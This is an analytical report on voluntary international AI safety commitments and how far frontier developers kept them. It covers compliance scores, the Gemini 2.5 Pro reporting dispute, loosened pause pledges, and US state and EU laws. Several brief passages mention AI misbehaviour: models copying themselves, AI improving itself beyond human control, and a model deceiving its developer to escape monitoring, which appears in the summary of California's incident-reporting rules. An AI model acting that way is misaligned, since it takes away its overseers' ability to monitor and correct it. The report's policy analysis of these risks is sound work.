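Supporters of voluntary agreements can point to how quickly the technology has changed. A treaty written in 2023 would probably have measured danger by the computation used in training. The following year, OpenAI's o1 showed that a model could also improve by computing for longer before it answers, which a cap on training computation would not cover. Governments can revise a voluntary text without waiting for dozens of parliaments to approve the change. They were also not ready to write precise rules. In late 2024, the American and British institutes gave the same model scores nine points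 apart on a reading test because they had run the test differently.

Those are good reasons to develop tests through voluntary cooperation, but they are weaker when deciding whether to stop a dangerous model. A company that stops alone may lose customers to a less careful rival, and a government that stops its own companies may fall behind another country. Each might be willing to stop if it knew the others would. A treaty with inspectors might provide that assurance, which a voluntary promise cannot.

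Governments could go beyond the present arrangements without agreeing to a global ban on advanced training. They could start by making a few modest duties binding, such as reporting serious incidents or registering large clusters of chips. Those duties would not require an agreed threshold for dangerous models, and the information would be useful even if governments never went further.

### The diplomacy of late 2026

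The UN now has two bodies for AI. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI assesses evidence, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings governments together. UNRIC's *From AI to ‘killer robots’* reports that the panel warned in June 2026 that AI might do catastrophic damage, either by itself or through human misuse. The first Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. According to GDN Online, it was meant to discuss rules, not to create a treaty.

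Guterres went further at a summit on AI safety in Barbados on 23 November, asking governments to develop within a year a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, with independent and credible oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). He also wanted countries to share information about serious incidents and near misses. The next day he told the Security Council that cooperation should include "common baselines for frontier AI systems" and common ways to verify risks, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). Ministers at Seoul had hoped to develop proposals for something similar by early 2025.

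At the 2026 General Assembly, 135 leaders raised concerns about AI, up from three in 2017, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). But Secretary-General Guterres can only ask governments to negotiate a safety framework. He leaves office at the end of December, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), so most of the year he proposed will fall to his successor. The framework also need not be a treaty, so governments could meet his deadline with another declaration.

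Britain is pursuing a narrower route, the G20 agreement that Andy Burnham first proposed in September, as described by Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*. On 30 November he gave the plan a name, the Manchester Compact, and four aims, set out in the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026):

- people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in;
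- developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly;
- independent experts can check how developers manage those risks;
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Burnham said the world was approaching a "dangerous tipping point" at which AI might improve itself without human control. The British AI Security Institute had told him that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). The institute is to publish details of proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami.

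The G20 includes both the United States and China, which makes it a better place than the G7 to negotiate limits on frontier AI. Burnham has not announced whether the compact would be binding, who would choose the independent experts, or what would happen to a developer that refused them. All four aims resemble earlier promises. The third would go further if developers had to admit the experts, because companies at Seoul and in Paris could still decide when outside checks were appropriate.

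American support is uncertain. In September President Trump and several technology executives reached an agreement based mainly on self-regulation, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026). Figures linked to Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX have called for a slowdown, while the heads of Nvidia and Meta want to press ahead. Some companies might therefore welcome a rule that also bound their competitors.

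### The six questions, agreement by agreement

The table compares the forms of agreement on the questions from the first section. So far, only proposals include penalties for a breach and inspectors with a right of entry.

| Agreement | Who promises? | To whom? | What? | By when? | Who checks? | What follows a breach? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments | 16 companies | Nobody named | Testing, security, openness | No deadline | Nobody | Bad publicity |
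| G7 code and reports | Companies that opt in | The public, through the OECD | To follow 11 actions and describe how | A new report each year | The OECD, for completeness only | Possible removal from the OECD's list |
| Summit declarations | Governments; in Paris in 2026, also companies | One another | Mostly to cooperate | Rarely a date | Nobody | Criticism |
| Seoul company commitments | 20 companies | The public and, for some details, governments | To set risk thresholds and stay within them | February 2025 for the first 16 frameworks | The company, and outsiders it invites | Bad publicity |
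| Pre-release testing | Companies and institutes | Each other | Access to new models | Before major releases | Institutes test models; nobody enforces access | Either side can stop |
| Agreements between institutes, and the Network | Governments and their institutes | One another | Joint tests and shared methods | Few dates | The members | Nothing set |
| Scientific report | Participating governments | One another | To support a shared review of evidence | Before each summit, at first | The chair, with comments from advisers | A government can leave |
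| Security guidelines | Nobody; agencies give advice | Businesses | Secure design and operation | No deadline | Customers or auditors, if they choose | Nothing |
| Council of Europe convention, not yet in force | States that ratify, and the EU | One another | To protect rights, democracy and the rule of law | First report within two years of joining | National bodies and a conference of members | Negotiation between members |
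| Certification of countries (proposal) | Certified countries | One another | To regulate developers to a shared standard | Before certification | An international organisation | Loss of trade in chips and AI goods |
| Red lines (proposal) | Governments | One another | To ban certain uses and behaviours | Agreement by the end of 2026 | Undecided | Undecided |
| Cap on computation (proposal) | Member states, led by the US and China | One another | No training above 10²⁴ operations | Chips declared within 120 days | International, American and Chinese inspectors | Sanctions, then action to disrupt the project |
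| Manchester Compact (proposal) | G20 governments | Undecided | Human control, openness, independent checks | Agreement sought in 2027 | Independent experts, not yet chosen | Undecided |

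## How well companies have kept their promises

A broken promise can bring an AI company bad publicity only if someone outside the company notices. Academics, campaigners and journalists have done most of the checking, relying largely on what the companies chose to publish.

### Scoring the White House commitments

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough check of the White House commitments. The researchers broke the eight commitments into 30 indicators, each based on a phrase from the text, and scored all 16 signatories on what they had published by the end of 2024. For each indicator, a company earned a point if its documents showed that it had done what the phrase required, and none otherwise. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator and agreed on 76% of them.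 The whole team settled the rest by discussion.

OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of 30 points (83%), followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, scored lowest, with four points (13%). The average was 53% according to the published paper's results section, 54% according to its abstract, and 52% according to the abstract on the journal's website.

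The seven original signatories averaged 69%, and the eight that joined in September 2023 averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments were closer to what the first group already did.

In the seventh commitment, for example, companies promise to empower their trust and safety teams, the staff who deal with harmful uses of a product. To earn the point, a company had to publicly identify such a team and document that it had adequate resources or the authority to act. Google and Inflection qualified with documents that described safety assessments before launch and powers to block malicious users. The other fourteen companies, including OpenAI, did not qualify.

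Under this rule, a company with a well-funded team that it has never written about scores the same as a company with no team. Wang and colleagues defend the rule on the grounds that the promises were public and the companies had spoken in favour of transparency. They also acknowledge that only the sixth commitment, on public reporting, commits companies to publishing anything. A zero on any other commitment therefore means that they found no public evidence of compliance, not that they found a breach.

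The distinction matters most for the security of model weights, where the average score was 17% and eleven companies scored zero. (The results section gives the average as 22.9%, but the individual companies' scores fit only 17%.) OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft did best, with two points out of three, and only Anthropic indicated that it had a programme for insider threats. A company has good reason not to describe its defences to potential thieves, but at least one company earned each of the three points, so it must be possible to disclose something without giving much away. A company that protected its weights perfectly but said nothing about it would also lose only ten percentage points from its total.

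Some other scoring choices inflated the companies' scores. Eight of the 16 got all four points for watermarking because they did not make models that generate sound or images. Without the watermarking commitment, the average would fall to about 47%. Meta earned the point for protecting children through its work with two child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The average is a rough measure of documented effort, and because the scoring has errors in both directions, the true rate of compliance could be higher or lower.

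A company could also earn a point for a weak effort. A year after the first companies signed, Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* reported that Google, Microsoft and Meta ran programmes that paid outsiders to find flaws, as they had promised. But the programmes excluded jailbreaks and cases where a model helps with misuse, and OpenAI's excluded problems with its models altogether. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who tracks the companies, said the promise was so vague that a company could arguably keep it even with a programme that had many exclusions.

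Stein-Perlman also found that Microsoft and Meta did not appear to test whether their models could copy themselves, which the commitments mention. Meta replied that it tested for autonomous hacking, which could be a precursor to self-copying. An OpenAI whistleblower told the Washington Post that the company had squeezed its internal tests of GPT-4o into one week and had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. OpenAI's later report to the OECD described months of testing by outsiders but did not mention the rush.

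### Rating the Seoul signatories

The clearest breach of the Seoul commitments is having no safety framework, and *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts eight signatories without one. It is harder to judge how much the other twelve have committed to in their frameworks.

Stelling and colleagues, most of whom work at the non-profit SaferAI, scored those twelve frameworks against standards adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Firm commitments ("we will") scored higher than tentative ones ("we may consider"). No company scored as high as 25% for defining how much risk it would accept.

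These scores are low partly because Stelling and colleagues deliberately set a standard that no AI company yet meets. They scored only what companies had written, so a company could do well even if it ignored its own framework or set its thresholds too high to catch a dangerous model. SaferAI had helped to write the framework of G42, which came third with 24%.

The broadest rating is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Seven outside experts graded nine companies in six areas, including risk assessment and information sharing, using evidence collected up to 3 June 2026. They based the grades on 37 indicators and chose how much weight to give each one. The Institute also surveyed the companies, and five responded.

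| Company | Signed at Seoul | State of its framework, June 2026 | Framework score, Stelling and colleagues | Framework grade, Future of Life Institute | Overall grade, Future of Life Institute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Published, mostly in operation | 34% | B− | C+ |
| OpenAI | Yes | Published, partly in operation | 33% | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Published, partly in operation | 20% | C | C |
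| Meta | Yes | Published, mostly in operation | 21% | C− | D+ |
| xAI | Yes | Published, partly in operation | 16% | D | F |
| Z.ai | Yes | Not published | – | D− | D− |
| Mistral | Yes | Not published | – | F | F |
| Alibaba | No | – | – | D− | D− |
| DeepSeek | No | – | – | F | F |

Two years after Seoul, only Anthropic and Meta counted as having put most of their frameworks into practice. Anthropic's entry is based on its own answer to the survey. The Institute cannot verify such answers and has to assume that companies' official reports are true.

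The two ratings agree on which frameworks are best, but they are not fully independent, because the Institute used SaferAI's indicators and some of its evidence. Stelling and colleagues put Meta's framework slightly ahead of Google DeepMind's because it makes more explicit commitments, while the Institute's experts preferred Google DeepMind's.

A company can receive a poor grade in the index without having broken a promise. The experts graded companies against an absolute standard of safety, so Alibaba and DeepSeek could receive poor grades for frameworks they had never promised to write. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the Institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on catastrophic risk, and several of the experts share its concerns. Mistral told Axios that the method penalises companies that release their weights,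 because their customers can add the safety controls they need. That may explain part of Mistral's overall grade, but not why the company has no framework, since Meta had also released the weights of its models and still published one.

### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

The best-documented accusation of a breach concerns Google. On 25 March 2025 the company released Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it said beat its rivals by "meaningful margins" on industry benchmarks. PauseAI, a campaign group, noted in its timeline that Google published nothing about safety testing that day. On 3 April a Google director said that the release was "experimental" and that a safety report would follow the full launch. By then Google had offered the model to all its free users, who numbered in the hundreds of millions. A few days later the company told Fortune (2025) that the model had been tested before its release.

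Twenty-two days after the release, Google published a short model card, a document describing a model and its tests. On 28 April it added a 17-page document with the results of specific tests. Google concluded that the model had made significant but not yet dangerous progress in areas such as hacking. It mentioned outside testers but did not name them.

In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter, published by PauseAI, that accused Google of "a troubling breach of trust". They asked the company to count a model as deployed once the public can use it, to publish safety reports on a fixed timetable and to name its outside testers (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*). Google DeepMind replied that it was keeping its Seoul commitments and that its models underwent rigorous checks, including by the British AI Security Institute. Google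 told TIME that the institute had received Gemini only after its release, though anyone who read only Google DeepMind's reply would probably have assumed that the institute had tested it beforehand.

The complaint about lateness is weaker than the one about testers. At Seoul, companies promised to report publicly on their models but did not say when, so Google missed no deadline. They also promised to explain how outsiders help to assess the models' risks, and Google took five months to name the British institute and three private testing companies. However, Google had not promised to give the institute early access.

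Companies promised to assess risks before deploying a model. If a release to hundreds of millions of people does not count as deployment because it is labelled "experimental", a company can use that label to delay its obligations. Google said it had completed its tests before the release, but nobody outside the company could examine the detailed results for almost five weeks.

Other developers had similar gaps. OpenAI published the safety report for Deep Research, its online research tool, 22 days after the launch. It published none for GPT-4.1, arguing that the model was "not a frontier model" because OpenAI's reasoning models did better on many benchmarks. This argument has some basis in the White House text, which covers only models more powerful than the current frontier. But it means that the company decides which of its products the promise covers.

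### xAI's late framework

xAI had only a draft framework at the Seoul deadline in February 2025. It published the final version on 20 August, six months late. In July, it released Grok 4 without a model card, although it had committed to sharing its test results.

xAI's draft framework had included specific thresholds for dangerous abilities. Stelling and colleagues note that Grok 4 exceeded the thresholds for hacking. A month later, xAI left those thresholds out of the final framework. A draft is not a firm commitment, and xAI may have had other reasons for the change. Even so, critics of self-chosen thresholds had warned that a company could drop a threshold after its model exceeded it.

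In the final framework, xAI defends its discretion on the grounds that the expected benefits of releasing a model may outweigh the risks that a benchmark identifies. This is reasonable in principle, since no benchmark is perfect, but the framework does not specify who makes that judgement. The Future of Life Institute moved xAI from fourth place to seventh in 2026, and the company did not return the survey, for the first time since the first edition.

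### Revising the promise to stop

According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause unilaterally if a model approached certain levels of danger. Its expert panel found that OpenAI's April 2025 framework let the company adjust its requirements in response to competitors. The panel judged that Google DeepMind had in effect cancelled the pause conditions in earlier versions of its framework, and that Meta had also backtracked.

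Anthropic's change drew the most criticism, partly because the company had published the first such framework. In February 2026 it replaced firm commitments about its own conduct with recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not promise to follow alone. Under the April 2026 version, Anthropic can justify going ahead with a model partly by comparing the model's abilities and safeguards with those of its rivals. If that comparison plays a major role in the decision, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to protect the company's public mission, must approve.

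The new framework is also stronger in some ways. Anthropic now publishes a report on the risks of its systems every three to six months, and the framework provides for outsiders to review such reports and check whether the company follows its own procedures. The experts gave Anthropic the best framework grade of the nine companies, although one expert wrote that its retreat had undermined safety frameworks "across the board".

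In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and the head of Google DeepMind said he would support a pause. Their condition was that well-resourced developers in several countries, including the United States and China, stop at the same time under terms that everyone could verify. None of them offered to pause first and risk losing customers to less careful rivals.

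At Seoul, however, the companies promised to hold back models that were too dangerous, with no exception for competition. A framework that allows a company to proceed because its rivals are no safer is hard to reconcile with that promise. Proving a breach would still be difficult, because companies are allowed to revise their approach if they publish the change and their reasons.

Some companies may have fallen short of that condition. Stelling and colleagues, whose scoring predates Anthropic's revision, found several commitments that had been weakened without a clear justification. They asked companies to keep a log of changes so that outsiders could distinguish a correction based on new evidence from a retreat. Legislation may also have made companies more cautious about what they promise, because California's frontier AI law allows fines of up to $1 million each time a developer violates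 its own framework.

### Which promises companies keep

Wang and colleagues' results for individual indicators show large differences between one promise and another.

| What companies promised | Companies with public evidence, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Report what a model can do | 16 |
| Join a forum for sharing information | 16 |
| Report inappropriate uses | 15 |
| Share information with other companies | 9 |
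| Share non-public information with government | 2 |
| Test for all the risks named in the commitments | 2 |
| Run a programme to detect insider threats | 1 |
| Help citizens understand the technology | 0 |

The promises at the top of the table are easy to keep. A report on a model's abilities also advertises the model, and every company got the point for joining a forum because it belonged to a consortium run by the American AI safety institute. Internal testing is more expensive, but the leading companies do it. The Future of Life Institute's experts found documented testing procedures at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including tests of models without their usual refusals. A company needs such tests anyway to learn what its product can do, and it decides how much of the results to publish.

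Companies are much less reliable at keeping promises that would let outsiders contradict them. The experts found that almost none had obtained a truly independent review of its safety tests. Google DeepMind and OpenAI paid some of their outside testers. OpenAI disclosed that external testing of its model had finished only after a period of broad use inside the company, and that it had no written requirement to report serious incidents to any outside body. Government access has improved since Wang and colleagues' cut-off, as more developers have agreed to reviews before release, but the public may still not see the findings.

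Promises to stop have a different weakness. Publishing a report is a task a company can complete, but a stopping condition doesn't restrict the company until a model comes close to meeting it. The company may then have to give up its best product, and it can still rewrite the condition. Four of the leading developers loosened their conditions within two years of the Seoul summit.

Outsiders cannot tell whether companies have kept their promises to secure model weights. The Future of Life Institute left the subject out of its grades because companies disclose so little about it. To avoid helping thieves, an auditor could inspect a company's defences and publish only whether they meet a standard, but neither the White House nor the Seoul commitments require companies to allow such audits.

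## Whether the agreements changed what developers do

In July 2024, a year after the White House commitments, companies were doing more red-teaming and more work on watermarks. It was still unclear whether they would have done this anyway, according to the Benton Institute's *AI companies promised to self-regulate one year ago. What's changed?* (2024). Nobody can observe what the companies would have done without the commitments, so the evidence for an effect has to be indirect.

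### Why high compliance can mislead

Political scientists faced the same problem with treaties. By the mid-1990s, a group of scholars known as the managerial school had found that states usually comply with international agreements for reasons that have little to do with enforcement. They attributed most breaches to vague wording, a lack of capacity or changed circumstances, and recommended openness, practical help and better ways of settling disputes.

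Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accepted the finding but rejected the conclusion that enforcement hardly matters. They imagine a school board member whose district has cut orchestra rehearsals by 75%. She hears few mistakes at concerts there or in a rival district that has made no cuts, and concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money. But her district's orchestra may have switched to easier pieces. States similarly choose what to commit to, and they rarely spend years negotiating a treaty they expect to break.

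They think it is more useful to ask how far a treaty requires states to depart from what those states would have done without it, a measure they call the depth of cooperation. Deep agreements are harder to sustain because states gain more by cheating on them. In one example, two countries start with tariffs of 100%. Each country can sustain a 5% cut by threatening the other with just two rounds of retaliation, but even a threat to end cooperation permanently can sustain a cut of no more than about 37%.

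The main punishment for breaking a White House or Seoul promise is bad publicity, so if this argument is right, companies should keep shallow promises and abandon or rewrite deep ones. They have broadly done so. All sixteen White House signatories reported what their models could do, but four leading developers later loosened their promises to pause. Wang and colleagues also gave the first signatories higher scores, which fits the argument because those companies probably had less to change.

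A shallow agreement can still lead to a deeper one. The 1985 convention on the ozone layer set no limits on the chemicals that damage it, but two years later governments agreed to binding limits in the Montreal Protocol. Regular meetings help governments learn what a stricter rule would cost, and members that already meet a standard may want to impose it on the others. Downs and colleagues would expect the stricter rule to need stronger enforcement.

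### A burst of frameworks around the deadline

To estimate roughly what would have happened without an agreement, Downs and colleagues suggest either assuming that nothing would have changed or extending the earlier trend. The number of safety frameworks rose from three before the Seoul summit to twelve by March 2025. Under the first assumption, the Seoul commitments account for all nine new frameworks.

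Extrapolating from the earlier trend gives a smaller estimate of the Seoul summit's effect. The first three frameworks appeared in the eight months before the summit. At that pace, three or four more would have appeared in the next ten months without it, so the summit would account for five or six of those published in that period. Three frameworks are too few to establish a reliable trend, but this estimate is fairer because it allows for the fact that the idea was already spreading.

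The dates of the frameworks are more persuasive evidence of the agreements' effect than the totals. Companies announced more than half of the twelve frameworks in 2025, according to the second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). METR had listed all twelve by March, so at least seven must have come out in the first three months of the year, around the deadline of 10 February. METR's total then stayed at twelve until at least December.

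If companies had mainly been following their own plans or copying one another, their frameworks would probably have come out further apart. Business customers may have wanted reassurance too, but they had no shared reason to want it that February.

Expected regulation is a stronger rival explanation. The EU's AI Act came into force on 1 August 2024, and the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), open for comment until 15 January, asked developers of the most advanced models to adopt a safety framework. Some companies were probably writing theirs with the EU in mind. But the EU's rules for these models did not apply until August 2025, so a company that cared only about those rules could have waited six months longer than the Seoul deadline in February. Companies may have written frameworks because they expected regulation, and published them in February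 because of the Seoul deadline.

The Seoul commitments therefore probably led several companies to publish a framework sooner than they would have otherwise, and some might not have written one at all without them. But Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had frameworks, and *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a history of British AI policy, points out that the commitments drew on these.

A company can publish a framework that only describes its existing practice, so publication alone doesn't show that it handles models differently. Companies can also act cautiously without a framework. Mistral and Z.ai both planned safety tests before releasing the weights of powerful models in 2026, although neither had published a framework by June. The repairs that Anthropic and OpenAI made after government testers found flaws are better evidence of changed conduct, because each repair followed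 a specific report. The two companies might have found some of the flaws without the government's help, but probably not all of them, or not as soon.

### Signatories and the companies that stayed out

All twelve frameworks on METR's list came from companies that signed at Seoul. At first sight this is strong evidence that signing matters.

However, a company that is willing to write a framework has little to lose by promising one. Three of the twelve had frameworks before they signed. The other nine may also have been more willing to write one than the companies that didn't sign, in which case they might have published something without the commitments.

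The comparison also mixes the effect of signing with that of nationality, because the most important developers that did not sign are Chinese. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* reports that none of the three Chinese companies that signed had published a framework either, so signing made no visible difference to whether Chinese companies published. In the Future of Life Institute's 2026 ratings, Z.ai, which signed, and Alibaba, which did not, both received a D− for their frameworks. Outside China, twelve of the seventeen signatories published, but there is no similar group of large developers that refused to sign to compare them with.

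DeepSeek, which had not signed the Seoul commitments, joined other Chinese companies seven months later in signing a domestic set that used some identical language. If the Seoul commitments influenced the Chinese text, comparing signatories with non-signatories would understate their effect, because some non-signatories had made similar promises.

### The reasons companies give

Companies cite the commitments when they defend their conduct. When Google DeepMind was accused of breaking its word over Gemini 2.5 Pro, it replied that it was keeping its Seoul commitments. It accepted them as a standard to meet, even though they were voluntary. The commitments have therefore had some effect on what companies feel they must justify in public.

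The agreements may have had less effect on what the companies do. A company that cites a promise may be presenting something it already planned to do as a public duty, which makes it look responsible without requiring it to change anything. Such a statement would be more convincing if the company had given something up to keep the promise, for example if it had delayed a profitable model and named the Seoul commitments as the reason. Google DeepMind instead cited them to defend a release it had already made.

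### From Seoul into European law

The promises may also have changed companies' conduct indirectly, by giving legislators a text to work from. The AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce large-scale risks, report serious incidents and protect their models from attack. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, published on 10 July 2025, sets out one way to meet these duties. Signing the code is voluntary, but a developer that does not sign must show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

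The first commitment in the code's safety chapter is to adopt a safety framework. The framework must contain risk tiers, the safeguards required for each tier, and criteria for deciding whether a risk is acceptable. These closely match clauses II to IV of the Seoul commitments. The code adds a requirement that developers give an unredacted copy to the EU's AI Office, which has legal powers, within five business days of approving the framework. The public may see only a summary. Developers must also log what they change and why, and review the framework at least once a year after putting a model on the market.

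The code also refers to other agreements of 2023 and 2024. The drafters chose which risks to list partly based on whether major international texts recognised them, and the second draft gives the G7 code of conduct and the interim scientific report as examples of such texts. The final version names the International Network of AI Safety Institutes as a possible source of information on risks. If the AI Office endorses the Network for this purpose, developers that follow the code must take the Network's information into account. Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the scientific report, also chaired one of the groups that drafted the code.

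These references show that the drafters used the voluntary agreements, but the drafters could equally have taken the idea for the code's safety framework directly from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind rather than from Seoul.

### Three American states

*SB 53*, which California's governor approved on 29 September 2025, opens with the legislature's findings that major developers "have already voluntarily established" the use and publication of frameworks as "an industry best practice". The legislature adds that not all developers report consistently or fully enough, so reporting must be mandatory. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, said in a press release that it "codifies these voluntary commitments to establish a level playing field".

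The statute credits the companies and mentions neither Seoul nor the White House, but its contents overlap with the commitments made at both. Large developers must publish and follow a framework that describes how they set thresholds, apply safeguards, use outside assessors and make revisions. The Seoul commitments included all of these requirements. Like the White House text, the statute also singles out the security of unreleased model weights. The Seoul commitments may have helped mainly by raising the number of frameworks from three to twelve, since publishing one is easier to call an industry practice when twelve companies do it.

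Legislators also closed some gaps in the promises. A developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. It must also publish a summary of its risk assessments by the time it releases the model, whereas Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro came out weeks after release. Under the statute, making a model available to others counts as release unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it, so a company would struggle to exempt a launch to hundreds of millions of people by calling it "experimental".

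New York's RAISE Act followed, and legislators later brought it closer to California's SB 53, for example by adopting the same revenue threshold for large developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026. Its engrossed text, a late but not final version, lists the same ten topics for a framework as SB 53, in the same order and almost the same words (Illinois General Assembly, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*). Because developers sell their models nationwide, the three laws together amount to a national standard in practice, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

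| | Seoul commitments | EU code and AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applies from | May 2024 | August 2025; enforcement from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audits from 2028 |
| Safety framework | Published | Given to the AI Office; summary published if needed | Published | Required | Published |
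| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | None | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger |
| Largest fine | None | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Outside checks | If the company chooses | Independent evaluators, with exceptions | Company describes its use of outsiders | No audit | Independent audit every year |

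### What the laws add

Incident reporting is the clearest addition. The G7 code had asked developers to "work towards" it but set no deadline. Under the EU code, a developer has two days to report that its model was involved in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, and ten for a death. California's statute covers incidents such as an injury resulting from the theft of model weights, or a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring in a way that greatly increases catastrophic risk. Companies report these to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which keeps the reports out of public records and publishes anonymised totals each year.

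Illinois is the only one of the three states to require an independent audit, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that New York's legislators included audits in earlier drafts but dropped them from the final act. Under Illinois's engrossed text, the auditor cannot have a financial interest in the developer and gets access to unredacted documents. The developer must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

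An independent audit would give outsiders an account, which they have lacked since 2023, of whether a company keeps its written commitments. However, the auditor checks the company only against the law and the company's own framework, so a company that follows an undemanding framework could still pass.

The states' fines are small for the companies concerned. California counts a developer as large if it and its affiliates had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year, so a fine of $1 million is less than 0.2% of that revenue. By the reasoning of Downs and colleagues, a fine of that size may be enough to make a company file a report on time, which costs it little, but is unlikely to make it withhold its best product.

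### The promise the laws mostly leave out

California's statute has no equivalent of the Seoul promise to hold back a model whose risks stay above the company's thresholds. A developer must describe how it reviews its safeguards when deciding whether to release a model, and it must follow its own framework. The state can therefore fine a developer for ignoring a stopping condition only if the developer's framework includes one, and Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation of a framework.

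New York's legislators first passed a bill that went further. It required developers to avoid releasing models that pose unreasonable catastrophic risks, according to *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), a paper by the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation. This limit would not have depended on what a company had chosen to write, and the group argued that it would give the state recourse against companies that fail to protect the public.

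The EU code comes closest to the Seoul promise. Before putting a model on the market, a developer must decide whether its risks are acceptable. If they are not, the developer must add safeguards and reassess the risks. The developer still chooses the criteria, as under the Seoul promise, but must justify them to the AI Office. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has also had the power to demand information or access to a model, or to order a recall, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

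Using those powers takes skilled staff. When the code came out, the experts who had led the drafting of its safety chapter urged the Commission to expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people. In their statement, published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they cited the British AI Security Institute as a model for recruitment, even though it has no regulation to enforce.

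The legal thresholds may also miss some developers that stayed out of the Seoul commitments. Training DeepSeek-V3, for example, took less than a third of the computation that triggers the EU's strictest duties, and about a thirtieth of California's threshold.

### Did the promises delay regulation?

Voluntary promises can also give governments a reason to delay legislation. In 2023, American officials called the White House commitments a bridge to government action, but three years later the main American rules written for frontier AI come from state governments. When asked about mandatory rules in 2024, the British technology ministry pointed to the agreements reached at Seoul.

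Events in California give some support to this suspicion. In September 2024, four months after Seoul, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, an earlier bill by Wiener that would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Newsom then appointed the expert group whose advice led to SB 53, which mainly requires large developers to do things the leading ones had already promised. New York's legislators had originally set maximum fines of $10 million, or $30 million for repeat violations, but according to Morrison Foerster they later cut both by 90%, which brought them closer to California's.

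Under a separate bill in the Illinois General Assembly, a developer with a suitable safety protocol would be treated as meeting one of the bill's requirements if it agreed to be bound by the EU's safety rules or made a qualifying agreement with a federal agency.

The dates fit less well with the theory that the promises delayed legislation. The AI Act came into force ten weeks after the Seoul summit, and three American states enacted frontier AI laws within 26 months of the summit. Congress had not passed such a law before the White House commitments either, so its inaction since then is weak evidence that the promises delayed one.

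Lobbying is a simpler explanation for weak or late laws. According to a California State Assembly analysis, two industry associations opposed SB 53 and three more opposed it unless amended, although much of the bill codified what leading developers already did. Companies and their associations had reasons to resist regulation with or without the Seoul commitments.

Anthropic, by contrast, supported the bill. A developer that already publishes a framework gives up little when the law requires one, and it gains if its rivals must do the same work. Existing frameworks also make it harder for other companies to argue that the requirement is impractical, so the promises may have sped up legislation.

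The promises more plausibly affected the content of the laws than their timing. Legislators who start from existing practice can act sooner and meet less resistance, but they are likely to end up with duties that the leading companies find easy to accept. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* presents SB 53 as a first step that builds evidence for later regulation. If legislators use the incident reports and audits to write stricter rules, the promises of 2023 and 2024, which required little change from companies, will have led to larger changes, though only after states added penalties.
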